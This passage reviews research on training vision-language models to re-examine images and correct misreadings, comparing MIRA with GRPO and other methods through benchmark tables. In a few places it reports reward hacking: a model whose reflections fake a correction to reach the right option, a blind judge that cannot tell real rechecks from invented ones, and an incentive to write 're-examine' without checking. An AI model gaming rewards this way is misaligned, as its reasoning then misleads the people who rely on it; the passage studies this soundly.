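Accuracy on inputs with a false description rose from 19.48% to 50.66% after training. Much of this gain is general improvement, because accuracy on ordinary inputs also rose, from 43.51% to 68.69%. Accuracy on falsified inputs went from 45% to 74% of the accuracy on ordinary ones, though the two sets contained different questions. Yin and colleagues do not report this test for a model trained with plain GRPO, so the results don't show how much the planted errors contributed.

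They do make that comparison on ordinary benchmarks, where nothing is planted:

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse | WeMath | MATH-Vision | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIRA | 75.2% | 53.8% | 70.7% | 29.0% | 57.2% |
| No correction reward | 73.8% | 53.2% | 70.7% | 29.0% | 56.7% |
| No correction reward, cues in all eight responses | 73.6% | 52.6% | 68.8% | 28.4% | 55.8% |
| No correction reward, no cues | 70.9% | 51.8% | 68.8% | 29.0% | 55.1% |
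| Plain GRPO | 72.9% | 51.5% | 68.8% | 29.3% | 55.6% |

The 7-point gain reported in the abstract is relative to the untrained model, and GRPO alone gains about 5.5 points. On three other Qwen models, MIRA beat GRPO by 1 to 2 points on average.

Training with planted errors but no cues did slightly worse than training without planted errors. According to Yin and colleagues, this model learns to ignore the description and go straight to an answer, which the answer reward still reinforces. The deficit comes almost entirely from 20 questions on MathVista, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the planted errors clearly brought no benefit on their own.

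MIRA's gains probably don't come only from harder questions. A false description makes an easy question harder, so fewer groups consist entirely of right answers and more groups give GRPO a training signal. But the version without cues used the same false descriptions and gained nothing.

### More corrections, including false ones

Yin and colleagues also had a judge look for *reflections* in the benchmark responses, meaning places where the model explicitly reconsiders something it wrote. A *false correction* is a revision that introduces an error.

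| Benchmark and training | Accuracy | Responses with a reflection | Right answers among those | False corrections, share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, GRPO | 72.9% | 4.1% | 85.4% | 0.30% |
| MathVista, MIRA | 75.2% | 5.4% | 66.7% | 0.20% |
| MathVerse, GRPO | 51.5% | 8.9% | 57.8% | 0.30% |
| MathVerse, MIRA | 53.8% | 15.8% | 69.8% | 1.07% |

On MathVerse, false corrections rose from 12 to 42 among 3,940 responses. More frequent reflection explains only part of the increase, because the rate of false corrections among responses with a reflection also rose, from about 3.4% to 6.7%. Overall, the model still gave about 90 more right answers.

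Visible self-correction explains almost none of the gain on MathVista. MIRA gave 23 more correct answers than GRPO, but the number of correct answers containing a reflection rose only from 35 to 36. The model may have learned to read more carefully the first time or to reason better, but these figures don't show which.

In some failures, the model corrected its reading but kept using the reasoning it had built on the misreading.

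A cue still made a large difference after training, although Yin and colleagues describe self-correction as an internalized behaviour of the trained model. On 500 more examples with planted errors, the model reflected in 42.2% of responses without a cue and in about 90% with one. The cue also raised accuracy from 42.2% to 54.7%.

### Rewarding a second look without planting errors

In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) build training examples from the model's own responses. The model receives the image again with its earlier reasoning and writes a reflection that corrects, rechecks or adds to its first reading of the image. The team then fine-tunes the model only on the results that end in the right answer. Some of these examples therefore correct errors the model made on its own. However, the paper's training formula covers the whole response, which would include the initial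 misreading, whereas MIRA's training leaves the misreading out.

Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward that gives a weight of 0.6 to the right answer and 0.4 to a useful reflection. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model whose instructions state that it cannot see the image, scores the reflection independently of the answer. It judges whether the response reads as if the model being trained had looked again and found something new. Because it can't check the number against the image, "Looking again, March stands at 45" could pass as easily as the same sentence with 40.

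The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 76.4% to 84.3% on the small-object test V\* and from 49.2% to 53.1% on MathVerse. No ablation removes the reflection reward, so its share of the gains is unknown. Performance peaked after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning and collapsed after 150, which Lv and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. In one of their examples, the model calculates a circle's diameter as 10. Its reflection mentions a right angle in the diagram but doesn't correct the calculation. The model then gives the "actual length" as $10\sqrt{2}$ and picks the right option.

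Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, train a model to check the output of visual tools, such as an object detector and a zoom function. They fine-tune it on about 4,000 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model verifies a result, retries a tool that failed or relies on its own view of the image instead. For responses that contain the word "re-examine", the reward then adds 1 if the answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

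This penalty discourages empty doubt, but it also discourages checking when the model is unsure. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and checking would raise the chance of a right answer from 30% to 40%. The expected reward is 0.3 without checking and $0.4 + (0.4 - 0.6) = 0.2$ with it. A confident model gains by writing the word whether or not it checks.

The correction reward nevertheless raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 56.8% to 61.2% on BLINK-HARD, a set of difficult perception questions. Adding a reward for locating objects accurately raised it to 63.9%. The finished model scored 55.4% on MathVista, down from 61.2% before any training, but adding mathematics and science data recovered most of the loss. Re-examining an image could also reinforce a mistake. When asked to classify a pest control product, the model read the label "Neem Oil Extract" correctly but chose the wrong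 category, then took the same label as confirmation when it re-examined the image.

### From planted errors to the model's own

MIRA's model produced a reflection for 43% of inputs with a planted error, but in only 5.4% of its ordinary MathVista responses. Most of those ordinary responses were right, so a low rate is partly appropriate. But only 18 of the roughly 248 wrong responses contained a reflection. If perception errors account for about half of the wrong answers, as Tu and colleagues found for the same base model, then more than 100 misreadings remained, most without a reflection.

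Cues that work on planted errors can fail on natural ones. In Tsui's text-only experiments, adding "Wait" after a planted error removed 89.3% of the gap between how often models corrected errors in their own words and errors from the user. When Ding and colleagues added "Wait" to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's own responses, only 0.3% changed from wrong to right, although about a fifth had been wrong. The models and tasks differ, but Tsui found a similar limit within his own study. When he showed models their own uncorrected errors as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

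One likely reason is that a planted falsehood contradicts something the model can see or already knows. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes models using general knowledge to reject planted reasoning, for example that a kite is usually high in the sky and so is unlikely to be below a volleyball. A model can't use general knowledge to work out whether sales in March were 40 or 45, and it may repeat the misreading when it looks again.

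Showing the model the image again may help. *ReGround* (2026) reports that training on good examples of re-examination brought negligible gains unless the model also received the image's tokens a second time. MIRA and the method of Lv and colleagues improved scores without showing the image again, so it remains unclear whether this step is necessary.

Training can also start from a model's own failures instead of planted ones. Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026), in *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, store a model's failed attempts, let it continue from them later, and update it only on the continuation. In one task, the model proposes a path through a maze and gets back the maze with that path drawn on it. Trained this way, Qwen3-VL-4B solved 52.2% of mazes larger than those in training, compared with 36.0% after plain GRPO. Fine-tuning had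 already taught the model to revise its paths, but plain GRPO led it to propose one path and stop.

The drawn path gives the model new visual evidence about its mistake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks, such as open-ended questions about photographs, offer no such feedback.
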